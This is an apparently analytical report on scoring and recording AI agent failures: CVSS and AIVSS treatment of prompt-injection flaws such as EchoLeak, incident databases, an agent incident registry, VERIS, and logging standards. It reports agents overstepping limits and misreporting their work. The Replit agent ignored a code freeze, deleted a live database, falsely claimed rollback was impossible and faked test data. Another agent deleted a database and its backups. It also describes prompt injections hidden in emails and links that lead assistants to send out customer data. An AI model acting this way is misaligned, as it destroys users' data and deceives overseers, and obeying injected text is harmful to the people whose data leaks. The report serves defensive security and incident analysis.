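Attack Complexity is the CVSS 3.1 metric that comes closest to recording that an attack works only some of the time. It is Low if an attacker can expect "repeatable success" and High if success takes measurable effort or depends on conditions the attacker cannot control. If the hidden passage in variant A works in 6 per cent of runs, a single email will probably fail, which suggests High, but sending fifty takes almost no effort, which suggests Low. For EchoLeak, choosing High instead of Low would have lowered the score from 9.3 to 7.5. Neither value shows whether an attack works in 6 per cent of runs or 60.

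User Interaction causes a similar problem. FIRST defines interaction as required if a separate user "or user-initiated process" must participate. The employee in EchoLeak clicked nothing malicious, but Kumar and colleagues point out that Copilot retrieved the email during an interaction the employee had started. That seems to meet the definition, yet Microsoft and NIST both chose None. Had they chosen Required, Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 and NIST's 6.5. Variant A raises the same question because an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. If the assistant checked the mailbox every few minutes without being asked, None would clearly be correct.

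No base metric measures how much an agent may do without human approval. If an attack requires a particular configuration, the analyst must score the product as if it were configured that way. An attack that works only when a company has switched off approval therefore gets the same base score as one that works on every installation. A company that has kept approval on can lower its own score with the environmental metrics, which replace the base values with local ones. This adjustment does not appear in the public record.

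The data and systems an agent's tools can reach also depend mostly on the installation. The same connecting software might give one company's assistant access to a public list of opening hours and another's to every customer record. Base scores assume a reasonable worst case across all installations, which is hard to define for software that can connect to almost anything.

These choices can change variant A's score from 6.5 to 10.0. The score is 6.5 if the employee's request counts as interaction, scope is unchanged and only confidentiality is lost. It is 8.6 if the request does not count and the customer database is under a separate authority. If the analyst also counts the assistant's power to alter or delete any record, the score is 10.0. FIRST treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application, so scope depends on whether the company's other software uses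 the database too.

Variants B and C fit the formula even less well, because half of its metrics describe an attacker. In variant B, where the assistant deletes live records by mistake, an analyst could record a high loss of integrity, but there is no attacker whose distance or privileges they could assess. Variant C would score 5.3 if a stranger could deliberately obtain another customer's address by giving a surname. If the disclosure is accidental, the analyst has no sensible way to fill in the exploitability metrics.

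### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in November 2023. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, the new version removes the Scope metric, and analysts instead rate losses to the vulnerable system and to any subsequent systems separately. Microsoft and NIST could still disagree about where Copilot ends when scoring EchoLeak, but readers would see which system each believed had suffered the loss.

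User Interaction now has two values for attacks that involve the user, Active and Passive. According to Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, Active means the user deliberately does something with the attacker's material, such as enabling macros in a document, while Passive covers ordinary activity in which the user could not have spotted the attack. Passive suits both EchoLeak and variant A well. Scorers no longer have to choose between ignoring the employee's part and treating it like a careless click.

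A new metric, Attack Requirements, records whether an attack depends on conditions in the vulnerable system. The standard example is a race condition, where an attack succeeds only if two operations occur in the right order, so the attacker may have to try several times. A prompt injection that works only in some runs is similar, and an analyst could reasonably mark the requirement as present. But the metric has only two values, so it cannot record how often the injection succeeds.

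FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also describes supplemental metrics that don't affect the score, including whether an attacker can automate the attack, how easily the system recovers and whether people could be physically hurt. The guide's framework for extensions would let a group record an agent's autonomy in an agreed format.

So far these options have made little difference to AI records. The security company Tenable used version 4.0 to score the Windsurf flaw, in which a file's name could carry instructions to a coding tool. In the GCVE record, the score is 4.6, attack requirements are set to None and user interaction is set to Active. Tenable left all the supplemental metrics undefined.

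### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026 (Huang, 2026) and was still current in mid-2026, according to the security company Spektion (2026).

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors: autonomy, access to tools, control by natural language, use of context, variability of behaviour, opacity, memory, changes of identity, interaction with other agents, and ability to modify itself. An agent that needs a person's approval for every action gets 0 for autonomy, for example, and one that acts freely in a production system gets 1. The total, F, goes into this formula:

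AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

T is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker gives malicious instructions to a public-facing agent, which uses internal code-generation tools to infect the company's systems. The CVSS 4.0 score is 9.4. The agent scores 1 on each of eight factors and 0.5 each on memory and self-modification, so F is 9. With T at 0.97 and no mitigations, the increase is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52, which brings the score to 9.9.

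That increase makes no practical difference, because OWASP advises treating scores in the same severity band as equivalent, and both are Critical. The increase is much larger for low scores. This agent's factors close 87 per cent of the gap between any CVSS score and 10, so a trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would get 8.7. OWASP accepts that a minor flaw can score highly and recommends restricting the agent in such cases rather than focusing on the patch. That advice is sensible, but because the score mostly reflects the agent, a team with twenty flaws in one such agent would learn little from the scores about which to fix first.

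OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor can take the final score below it. Strong mitigations multiply the score by 0.67, which would reduce the tool misuse example to 6.6, compared with its CVSS score of 9.4. No flaw with strong mitigations can score above 6.7, so none can be rated High. OWASP says the 0.67 is a provisional figure agreed among the framework's designers, which it intends to adjust as organisations report results.

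OWASP tells assessors to consider every system the agent can reach through its tools when they work out the CVSS score, and then to count access to tools again as one of ten factors. All ten have equal weight, even though OWASP's guide lists autonomy, tools and language as the most important for tool misuse.

The factor for changes of identity can miss the risk of a shared account. The support assistant always uses the same database account, so it gets 0 for this factor, the safest mark, even though that account lets it show one customer another's address in variant C. AIVSS gives a higher mark to an agent whose behaviour varies more, but it has no input for how often an attack works. Two attacks on the same agent, one successful in 6 per cent of runs and the other in 96, would get the same score if their CVSS scores matched.

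AIVSS captures autonomy and the reach of tools, which CVSS leaves out. But it starts from a CVSS 4.0 score, and OWASP warns against using version 3.1 scores. Someone would have to rescore EchoLeak under 4.0 before applying AIVSS to it, and variant B has no meaningful CVSS score to start from.

### Severity ratings and decisions without a formula

Some vendors rate AI flaws by their consequences. Under Microsoft's published severity classification for AI systems, a prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops one level, to important. Microsoft's classification therefore gives user interaction more weight than CVSS does.

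A company running a bug bounty only has to decide whether a report deserves payment. When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of its models' responses unless they also had a directly verifiable effect on the security of one of its services. Both companies therefore look for a security consequence beyond the model's output. Variant A would qualify on that basis if it occurred in the vendor's own product, but merely getting a model to break its content rules would not. Variant B would be hard to submit under either set of rules because it involves no attack.

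Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University with CISA, replaces the score with a decision. In CISA's version, an analyst answers a few questions in a decision tree to reach one of four outcomes. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track* means doing the same while watching for changes. Attend means fixing it sooner than usual, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible.

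The GCVE record for CVE-2024-3303, the GitLab flaw that exposed private issues, includes three of CISA's answers: there is no known exploitation, an attacker could not readily automate the attack, and the technical impact is total. The record alone does not yield a decision, because each organisation has to supply the remaining answer, which is how much its mission and the public's well-being depend on the affected system. A low or medium answer leads to Track, and a high answer leads to Track*.

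CISA gave the same answers for EchoLeak, except that it considered the attack automatable. The outcome is again Track for most organisations, but Attend where the stakes are high. The two flaws are much further apart in CVSS, where GitLab's scored 6.4 and EchoLeak 9.3. GitLab rated Attack Complexity as High, which lowered its flaw's score from 7.3 to 6.4. It also recorded a high loss of integrity, although its description mentions only the theft of information. Without that loss, the score would have been 4.8.

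SSVC bases decisions partly on the organisation's circumstances, which suits agents because the severity of a failure depends heavily on what each company has connected to them. OWASP's AIVSS team is working on a version of SSVC for agents. But SSVC's outcomes are meant for organisations that have something to fix, and Microsoft had already repaired EchoLeak on its own servers. SSVC also doesn't account for how often an attack works, and it sets no priority for an accident like variant B.

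### Who supplies the scores since April 2026

Until April 2026, NIST added its own severity score even if the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) had already provided one, which is why EchoLeak has two. NIST no longer routinely adds a second score. Anyone can request one by email, but NIST does not promise to provide it by a particular date.

The reason is again the 263 per cent growth in CVE submissions between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any previous year, but could not clear a backlog that had been growing since early 2024. It has moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, except for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which it had always prioritised. It also re-examines an amended record only if it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis.

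If Microsoft published EchoLeak today, its score of 9.3 would probably be the only one unless someone asked NIST for another. Vendors that act as CNAs have the same conflict of interest over scores as over identifiers, although Microsoft's score was the higher of the two here. More importantly, readers would no longer see how much the score depended on two debatable choices. They could still see the vendor's vector, since FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include its vector, but many AI records give too little detail for readers to check it.

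Some CNAs provide no score, and CISA sometimes adds one. In November 2025, it did this for several prompt injection flaws in Salesforce's developer tools. For one of them, CVE-2025-10875, CISA rated the technical impact as total under SSVC but the losses of confidentiality and integrity as only low under CVSS, for a score of 6.5, according to its entry at GCVE. The two ratings are hard to reconcile, and a company that sorts its patches by CVSS score would see only the milder one.

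## Public databases of AI incidents

Incident databases can record variant B, where the support assistant deletes live customer records by mistake, even though CVSS cannot sensibly score it because there is no attacker. Their editors start from an event or near miss and record who was involved and who was harmed. They rarely see the system itself and rely on journalists, researchers and the people affected, so a failure that nobody makes public usually gets no record.

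### How an event becomes a record

An entry in the AI Incident Database begins with a public report, usually a news article. An editor attaches the report to an existing incident or creates a new one. For example, *Report 5578*, an article from The Register about the Replit deletion, is one of five reports under that incident. The database lists 12 reports under Incident 1604, in which OpenAI models reportedly broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026.

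The editors also group near-identical failures. They call an event a "variant" of a known incident if it has the same causes, harms and AI system, even if the press never reported it. If two companies bought the same support assistant and both lost live records in the same way, the second loss could be filed under the first. Google's Gemini CLI agent reportedly deleted a user's files in the same month as the Replit failure, but that failure involved a different system and has its own incident number. The incident count therefore depends partly on how similar the editors consider two failures to be.

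Each incident has a date, a short description and lists of the alleged developers, deployers and harmed parties. The description usually includes what the editors know about how the system failed. Editors can also add codes from two optional schemes. The scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates realized from potential harm and includes a judgement about autonomy. The other, called GMF, covers a system's goals, its methods and the known or possible causes of its failure.

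The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it omits any event missing from that database. It adds codes for the severity of the harm, the kind of risk, and the cause, such as whether a person or an AI was mainly responsible and whether the outcome was intentional.

The OECD uses software to collect news articles, group those about the same event and classify each event as an incident or a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly have led to harm. AI also writes the summary and the reasons for the classification, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the content as its official view. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on human editors. Its scope is wider because it can include a controversy over an algorithm even if nobody can identify a particular failure.

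| Database | How entries are made | What one entry stands for | Information on mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors group public reports | One incident | Prose, with optional codes for autonomy and cause |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | MIT adds codes to existing incidents | One incident from the AI Incident Database | Broad codes for cause and type of risk |
| OECD monitor | Software groups and classifies news | One incident or hazard | An AI-written explanation |
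| AIAAIC | Editors work from public sources | One incident or controversy | A general description of the system |

Kumar and colleagues compared the documentation of these databases and found that none consistently required the details that matter most for agents. These include what the agent did, how independently it acted, which tools it had, what triggered the failure and whether a safeguard worked.

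### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent part of July 2025 building an application with Replit's AI agent. Users describe the software they want in ordinary language, and the agent writes and runs the code. Lemkin posted about the experiment on social media as it went along, and most of what the public knows about the failure comes from those posts.

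Lemkin had frozen the project and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission, but the agent ran commands that deleted the live database. According to Fortune (2025), this erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes it as saying that it "made a catastrophic error in judgment" and panicked. Many headlines presented this as a confession, but a model generates such an explanation in the same way as any other answer, and it may have little to do with what led to the commands. The agent also wrongly said that the database could not be rolled back, which delayed the recovery. It had reportedly also produced false test results and thousands of fictional users.

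Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised within days. He said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases, and was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. Separating the databases is a conventional safeguard that works regardless of why a model produces a destructive command.

Nobody seems to have published a full technical investigation of the incident. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a site with no named author, listed none as of June 2026. Without the agent's logs, outsiders cannot tell whether the freeze instruction was still in the model's prompt when it produced the commands or had dropped out during a long session, and these two problems would need different fixes.

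Several databases record the event. The table compares the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* with the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025).

| Field | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 |
| Author of the entry | A named editor, with machine-assigned MIT codes | AI |
| Alleged developer and deployer | Replit, its agent and several general descriptions such as "AI agent systems" | No separate field, but the summary names Replit |
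| Harmed parties | SaaStr, Lemkin, users of SaaStr's database, and developers using Replit in production | "Business" |
| Harm | Significant data loss and user distrust, described in prose | Economic or property harm, and reputational harm |
| Cause | Lack of capability or robustness; AI responsible; unintentional; after deployment | "Malfunction and misuse" while in use |
| Invented data | Listed alongside the deletion | Described as an attempt to cover up the deletion |
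| Recovery | The agent's claim that rollback was impossible was incorrect | "Permanent data loss" |

The most serious disagreement is about whether the data was recovered. An insurer reading the OECD entry would conclude that the data was permanently lost, while one reading the AI Incident Database would look for the cost of a delayed recovery. The word "misuse" is also puzzling, because nothing in the OECD summary suggests that Lemkin used the agent improperly. The entry's label for harmed parties omits the people whose details were in the database.

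The AI Incident Database gives the more careful account, although its list of developers and deployers mixes a company with types of software. It codes this incident only with the MIT codes. The entry lacks the optional fields for autonomy and technical cause, where readers could have learned more about the agent.

Both entries give too little detail to show whether a later failure repeats this one. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had misinterpreted a routine task. The outage lasted 30 hours. Preventing a third such case would require knowing which credentials each agent held, whether it had to ask for approval, and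 whether the same credentials gave access to the backups.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to make such comparisons easier. It covers events disclosed from 2022 to 5 September 2026 in which an agent acted, was the target of an attack or produced output that led a person to act. It also includes some security tests. It excludes most jailbreaks, in which a user merely gets a model to produce forbidden text, as well as deepfakes and studies of biased output.

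The researchers searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates. The sources included incident databases, CVE Records, GitHub advisories, researchers' articles, press reports and court documents. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, quotations, dates and titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, each with a permanent number and at least one supporting source.

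A record can represent an event, a criminal campaign, a coordinated advisory or a single vulnerability. The registry can therefore hold both EchoLeak, a product flaw, and the Replit deletion. If criminals later exploited a recorded flaw, the curator would create a second record only if the attack had its own source and raised a separate question about harm.

The registry keeps three questions apart that other databases often combine: who acted, how the event became public and whether anyone suffered harm.

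In 380 of the 487 records, the agent itself acted, meaning that it made the consequential request without a person choosing to make it, even if a person had started the session. The AI system was the target in 69, and in 36 a person acted on its output, for example by following bad advice. The remaining two show only that someone elicited a response.

The events became public in four ways:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
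|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an observed attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure: no attacker supplied the trigger | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure: a vulnerability or specific threat reported in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The Agent Incident Registry counts harm as realized only if a real party suffered a consequence, so it classifies even a successful test against a live product as a demonstration. EchoLeak therefore counts as a demonstration, even though a paper about it has "real-world" in its title. The Replit deletion counts as realized harm because Lemkin lost data, whether or not he could recover it.

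How an event became public does not determine whether it counts as harmful. Two responsible disclosures involved harm. In one, the cache of Microsoft's Copilot returned the contents of private code repositories and working passwords or keys. In the other, someone used an exposed access token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. One research demonstration counts as harmful because the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. Conversely, 18 attacks or attempts in the wild and five safety failures caused no documented harm.

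The rule also captures little about scale. Lemkin's loss and a campaign against thousands of people each count as one record with realized harm. The public sources were too incomplete for the researchers to analyse financial loss or whether the damage was reversible, so the registry's statistics would not show the disagreement over whether Lemkin's data was recoverable.

The 92 safety failures are the closest public counterparts to variants B and C. They include agents that ran destructive commands or published something without being told to, as well as accidents with physical machines such as robots. The share of these failures that involved harm is so high partly because an agent's harmless mistake is seldom worth reporting, and whoever notices it may just correct it.

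These records can still show what safety tests omit. Researchers compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests that combines 17 tools with 62 attacks. Every test places an attacker's instruction in the text that a tool returns, so an agent could pass them all and still delete the wrong table when asked to tidy a database.

### Why the shares are not failure rates

Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 81 (24 per cent) involve realized harm. Nobody knows how often comparable agents ran without trouble, so this figure is not the share of agents' tasks, or even of their failures, that cause harm.

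The share depends on what people publish, so it can change even if the agents do not. If security researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, it would fall from 24 to 19 per cent (81 of 436). A law that forced companies to disclose accidents would raise it.

Kumar and colleagues tested this by removing sources. None of the 75 records from the largest source involved realized harm, so removing them raises the share with harm to 31 per cent (81 of 261). Removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent (67 of 166). Only 14 of the 170 records removed in that step involved harm, probably because the largest sources mainly publish flaws found by researchers. The change shows that the original figure depends heavily on a few publishers, though 40 per cent is no better as an estimate of danger.

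Ordinary margins of error understate this problem. Treating the records as independent gives a 95 per cent range of 20 to 29 per cent. When the researchers resampled all the records from each source together, the range widened to 15 to 38 per cent. Neither range accounts for events that never became public.

Autonomy may affect how often AI systems cause harm, but this collection cannot show whether it does. Harm appears in 54 per cent of the records about fully autonomous agents and 8 per cent of those about assistants, which act mainly in response to a user. However, 76 of the 83 assistant records came from responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. When the researchers gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure types, the shares became 45 per cent for fully autonomous agents and 42 per cent for assistants.

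The labels are also uncertain because the second reviewer could see the curator's labels and no two people coded the records independently. The researchers marked 113 records where it was debatable who had acted. Among records where an agent acted, the share with harm was 33 per cent under the original labels and ranged from 27 to 42 per cent depending on how the debatable records were reassigned. This test covers uncertainty about who acted, but not mistakes in the other judgements.

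The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Such a company benefits if customers think agent failures are common and serious, and its staff decided what to include and how to label it. The researchers published their rules and data so others could check these decisions, but an independent process for corrections was not yet running when they froze the catalogue.

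The paper warns against using counts of the registry's records to estimate how common a problem is. The Agent Incident Registry's own website, however, invites researchers to use the data to "measure trends" and suggests that a query could settle whether goal hijacking causes most real-world agent incidents, even though a query can only count the registry's own records.

### MITRE's attack reports and the VERIS scheme

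MITRE publishes case studies in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and marks each one as an incident or an exercise. This resembles the registry's distinction between realized harm and demonstrated capability. Each case study sets out the attack step by step, with an ATLAS technique for each step, so it usually describes the mechanism in more detail than a general incident database does. In October 2024 MITRE also launched AI Incident Sharing, where organisations can submit incidents confidentially and members can receive anonymised information. A company might report a failure there that it would never publicise, but outsiders could not look it up.

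The Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS) is a scheme for describing security incidents of all kinds. The telecommunications company Verizon uses it for its annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). An incident compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach is an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have received data. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, from almost a hundred contributors.

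An analyst using VERIS records an actor, an action, an asset and an attribute, or who did what to which system and what kind of loss followed. Actions fall into seven categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. Because it includes error, VERIS is more useful for recording accidents than CVSS or ATLAS. *vcdb-merged.json*, which defines the fields for VERIS's public database of breaches, also lets an analyst mark an event as suspected or as a near miss, and record how long the victim took to discover and contain it.

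VERIS has no category for an AI agent as the actor. Its general definition looks broad enough, since Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* describes actors as entities that cause or contribute to an incident, intentionally or not. But an analyst has to place the actor in a category, and Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) defines these in ways that fit an agent badly:

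- Internal actors are employees, contractors, interns and other staff. An agent has an insider's access but is not a member of staff.
- External actors include criminals, governments, natural forces and even random chance. Chance might seem apt for a model that picks its words partly at random, but external actors typically have no trusted access.
- Partners are suppliers and other business associates. The supplier of an agent could qualify, but only if it initiated the incident.

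According to VERIS's *Threat Actors*, the actor field is compulsory, and analysts should enter "Unknown" if they have no idea which category applies. "Unknown" would be misleading for the Replit deletion, where everyone agrees on which system ran the commands. The most sensible choice is usually to name the person or organisation behind the agent and explain the agent's part in the notes, but a search of the actor field for failures caused by agents would then miss the case.

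Adding a category would be technically simple because VERIS keeps its lists of permitted values in a separate file, which its maintainers can update more often than the scheme itself. In *VERIS Actors*, part of Verizon's 2024 report, the team joked that it would not add "Evil AGI" to the list that year. By 2026 the team was advising companies to pay special attention to service and machine accounts because AI agents would probably use them.

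The action field is also hard to fill in. The scheme's file describes hacking as what a person does at a keyboard and malware as what a program does. In variant A, a person writes an email and a legitimate program carries out the remaining steps. Hacking seems the better choice, perhaps with the subtype "abuse of functionality", since version 1.3.6 of the file does not list prompt injection. But an analyst who chooses hacking must also record the route of attack, and the file's routes for hacking do not include email, so the closest accurate option is "Other".

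Verizon's figures also depend on who contributes data, so changes in them do not necessarily reflect changes in employees' behaviour. The share of breaches involving internal actors rose from 20 to 35 per cent in the 2024 report, partly because new contributors supplied breaches that the law required companies to disclose. Many of these were mistakes by employees. By 2026 the share had fallen to 12 per cent, in a year when Verizon collected much more data on extortion campaigns.

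### Where the three variants would go

Variant A, in which a stranger's email makes the assistant send out the customer table, is the most likely of the three to reach a public database, because the company may have to tell its customers and a journalist may write about it. The Agent Incident Registry would record that the agent acted, that the attack happened in the wild and that harm was realized. If a researcher had shown the same attack using invented customer data, the registry would record a responsible disclosure or research demonstration without harm. The MIT codes are less clear, because an analyst could choose either the stranger's deliberate attack or the assistant's unintended action as the main cause. In VERIS, variant A is a breach by an external actor.

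Variant B, the accidental deletion of live records, closely resembles the Replit case. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor could both describe it, and in the Agent Incident Registry it would be a safety failure with realized harm. Under VERIS it would be an incident but not a breach, because nobody outside received any data. The action would be classified as an error and the loss as one of availability. The analyst would have to choose whether to list the employee who made the request, the administrator who allowed the assistant to delete tables, or the supplier as the actor. But these records would exist only if someone spoke publicly or reported the event to a contributor. Lemkin posted about his loss as it happened, but most companies would probably restore a backup without disclosing the deletion.

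Variant C, where a customer receives another customer's address, would probably never reach the AI databases, since a single misdirected address is rarely news. If it became public, the Agent Incident Registry would likely count it as realized harm, as it did when Copilot's cache returned private code. The VERIS label "misdelivery" already covers information sent to the wrong person. Verizon could count the case if one of its contributors learned of it, but the data is anonymised, so neither customer could find the record. The label would also make the failure look like an employee's mistyped email address, when the cause was an assistant allowed to read every customer's row.

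## Access records and activity logs of AI agents

The company in variant C may never learn that its assistant gave one customer another customer's address, but its database probably logged the query that fetched it. Software writes logs automatically, even when nobody has noticed a problem, so logs cover many events that are never reported to an incident database. How much an investigator can learn depends on which steps the company logged and whose identity each entry records.

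### One request in an ordinary system and in an agent

Suppose an employee uses a conventional support application to look up a late order. She logs in, and the application records her username, the time and the page she opened. The application then queries the database, often through one account that it uses for all employees. The database logs that account, the query and perhaps the number of rows returned. It doesn't record her name, but an investigator can usually connect the two entries because a programmer wrote the query in advance, so opening that page always produces the same kind of query. Many applications also attach one request number to everything a single click triggers.

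If she asks the support assistant to deal with the customer's email instead, no programmer has decided what happens next. The model chooses a query after reading her request and the email, and it may call several more tools before it answers. Reconstructing this takes a longer record:

| Step | What the log should hold |
|---|---|
| User identity | The employee or customer who made the request |
| Agent identity | Which agent ran, with the versions of its model, instructions and settings |
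| Delegated credential | The access the agent used, and on whose behalf |
| Prompt | The request and the standing instructions sent to the model |
| Retrieved items | Each email, file or database row added to the prompt, and its origin |
| Tool call | The tool's name and the exact arguments, meaning the details passed to it |
| Policy decision | The rule that allowed or blocked the call, and anyone who approved it |
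| Result | What the tool returned or changed |
| Output | The answer, and who received it |

The entries also need a common identifier and reliable timestamps. Timestamps help rule out causes, since an email that the model read after making a query cannot have caused that query.

Several companies may hold parts of this record. In a white paper comparing Copilot with competing products, Microsoft describes how other suppliers' AI applications read SharePoint files on behalf of a signed-in user and may then process the data outside the customer's Microsoft 365 environment. Microsoft has a commercial reason to stress that risk, but in that setup one company can indeed have the record of the file being read while another has the record of what the model did with it.

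### What a shared account hides

The support assistant uses the same database account for everyone. If that account is called support_bot, the database log for the three variants might contain these entries:

| Variant | Account | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | support_bot | Read the whole customer table | Success, 48,210 rows |
| B | support_bot | Delete the table customers_north | Success |
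| C | support_bot | Find customers with the surname Novak | Success, 2 rows |

The first entry might set off an alarm because of its size, unless a monthly report also reads the whole table. The second looks wrong only to someone who knows that customers_north held live records. The third looks like every other search the assistant makes.

In variant C, the leak happens after the database returns the two rows, when the model puts the wrong address in its reply. The database's log entry would have been the same if the model had used only the right customer's row, so even a very detailed database log could not distinguish the leak from a correct answer. An investigator also needs the reply and the identity of the person who received it.

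A delegated credential would fill part of this gap. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, an access token can identify both the agent and the person whose authority the agent is using. The system that receives the token can apply that person's permissions and log both names. In variant C, a token limited to the customer who wrote in would have kept the other customer's row out of the search.

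The access record would help less in variant A if the employee who asked for the summary is allowed to export the customer table, because the export would then be within her permissions. A log containing only her name would suggest that she had ordered the export, so the entry has to show that an agent acted for her.

ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes an attack that began when a user clicked a crafted link. Copilot could then treat text in the link as an instruction, search data the user was entitled to see and include it in external requests. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and issued CVE-2026-42824. Researchers had demonstrated the attack, but there were no reports of criminals using it. Because the reads themselves were permitted, ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for odd links and abnormal connections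 to an image service, and to reconsider how much data each user can reach.

### A worked log for the three variants

A fuller activity log separates the variants much more clearly. The details below are invented, like the assistant itself.

| Field | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Employee 17 | Employee 23 | Customer 5108 |
| Agent | Support assistant, version 12 | Support assistant, version 12 | Support assistant, version 12 |
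| Credential | support_bot, no person named | support_bot, no person named | support_bot, no person named |
| Request | Summarise this morning's mail | Remove the old test tables | Where is my order? |
| Retrieved items | Email 881 from an outside sender, including its hidden text | A list of the database's tables | The customer's earlier messages |
| Tool calls | Read the customer table; email it to an outside address | Delete test_1, test_2 and customers_north | Search for the surname Novak |
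| Policy decision | Allowed, no approval required | Allowed, no approval required | Allowed, no check on whose rows they were |
| Result | 48,210 rows read, one email sent | Three tables deleted | Rows for customers 5108 and 7733 |
| Output | A summary for employee 17 | A note that the test tables are gone | A reply to customer 5108 with 7733's address |

In variant A, the outside address appears in email 881 and nowhere in the employee's request. This is strong evidence of an injection if the log contains the email as the model received it. A copy showing only what a person would see on screen would omit the white text. If the log lacks the retrieved items, an investigator might conclude that the assistant exported the table on its own and record an attack as a no-adversary failure.

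Identifying variant B requires comparing the request with the tool call's arguments. The employee asked the agent to delete test tables, but the third table it deleted was not a test table. The list of tables also matters, because a live table with "test" in its name would suggest a different mistake. It is harder to conclude that no attacker was involved, because that depends on finding no hostile text in the log, which is weak evidence if the log omits some of what the model read.

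In variant C, the investigator has to compare the customer number in the request with those in the result and the reply. A log that counts rows without identifying them would show that two came back, but not that one belonged to another customer.

The policy field should also record whether a rule approved the call or no rule existed, because "allowed" could mean either. In all three variants, the missing check is part of the explanation. Since administrators can change an agent's settings, the version number should link to a record of who changed them and when. The log of the failure alone would not show, for example, that someone had switched off an approval step the week before.

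### Fields in current standards

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. It describes a request as a trace made up of spans. Each span is one timed operation, such as a database query, and can contain other spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a call to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers operations such as creating an agent. In April 2026 the model-call span still had the status "Development", so developers could not rely on its fields staying the same.

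| Step | Closest match in OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|
| User identity | General user fields, outside the AI conventions |
| Agent identity | gen_ai.agent.id, gen_ai.agent.name, gen_ai.agent.version |
| Delegated credential | No dedicated AI field |
| Prompt | gen_ai.input.messages |
| Retrieved items | A retrieval span |
| Tool call | gen_ai.tool.call.arguments |
| Policy decision | No dedicated AI field |
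| Result | gen_ai.tool.call.result |
| Output | gen_ai.output.messages |

The conventions suit a developer who wants to know why a workflow failed. TinyFish's commentary on them points out that an auditor would ask who authorised the agent, under what limits, and whether those limits held. The agent fields identify the software that ran but don't record the delegation, so for the support assistant they would contain the same values in all three variants. A company can add its own fields for the credential and the policy decision, but another company's tools may not be able to interpret them.

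The definitions are also recent. According to a release history compiled by the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added details of tool calls and version 1.40 added the retrieval span. Logging software that follows version 1.37 may therefore record a model's answer without a standard entry for the documents behind it. By June 2026, OpenTelemetry had marked the AI fields as moved to a separate repository. Suppliers do not always use the official field names. The documentation of Axiom, which sells log storage, lists gen_ai.tool.arguments instead of the official gen_ai.tool.call.arguments, so a search for one name would miss entries under the other.

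Amazon Web Services, Splunk and other companies launched the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) in 2022 so that security products could exchange events in one format. An OCSF event can describe the actor, the operation and its outcome, and the description of the actor can include an authorisation decision and the policy behind it. This makes an OCSF event an obvious place to record two of the weaker steps in the table. But a company would still have to connect an OCSF event about a database query to the prompt and the retrieved email, which it may keep in an OpenTelemetry trace.

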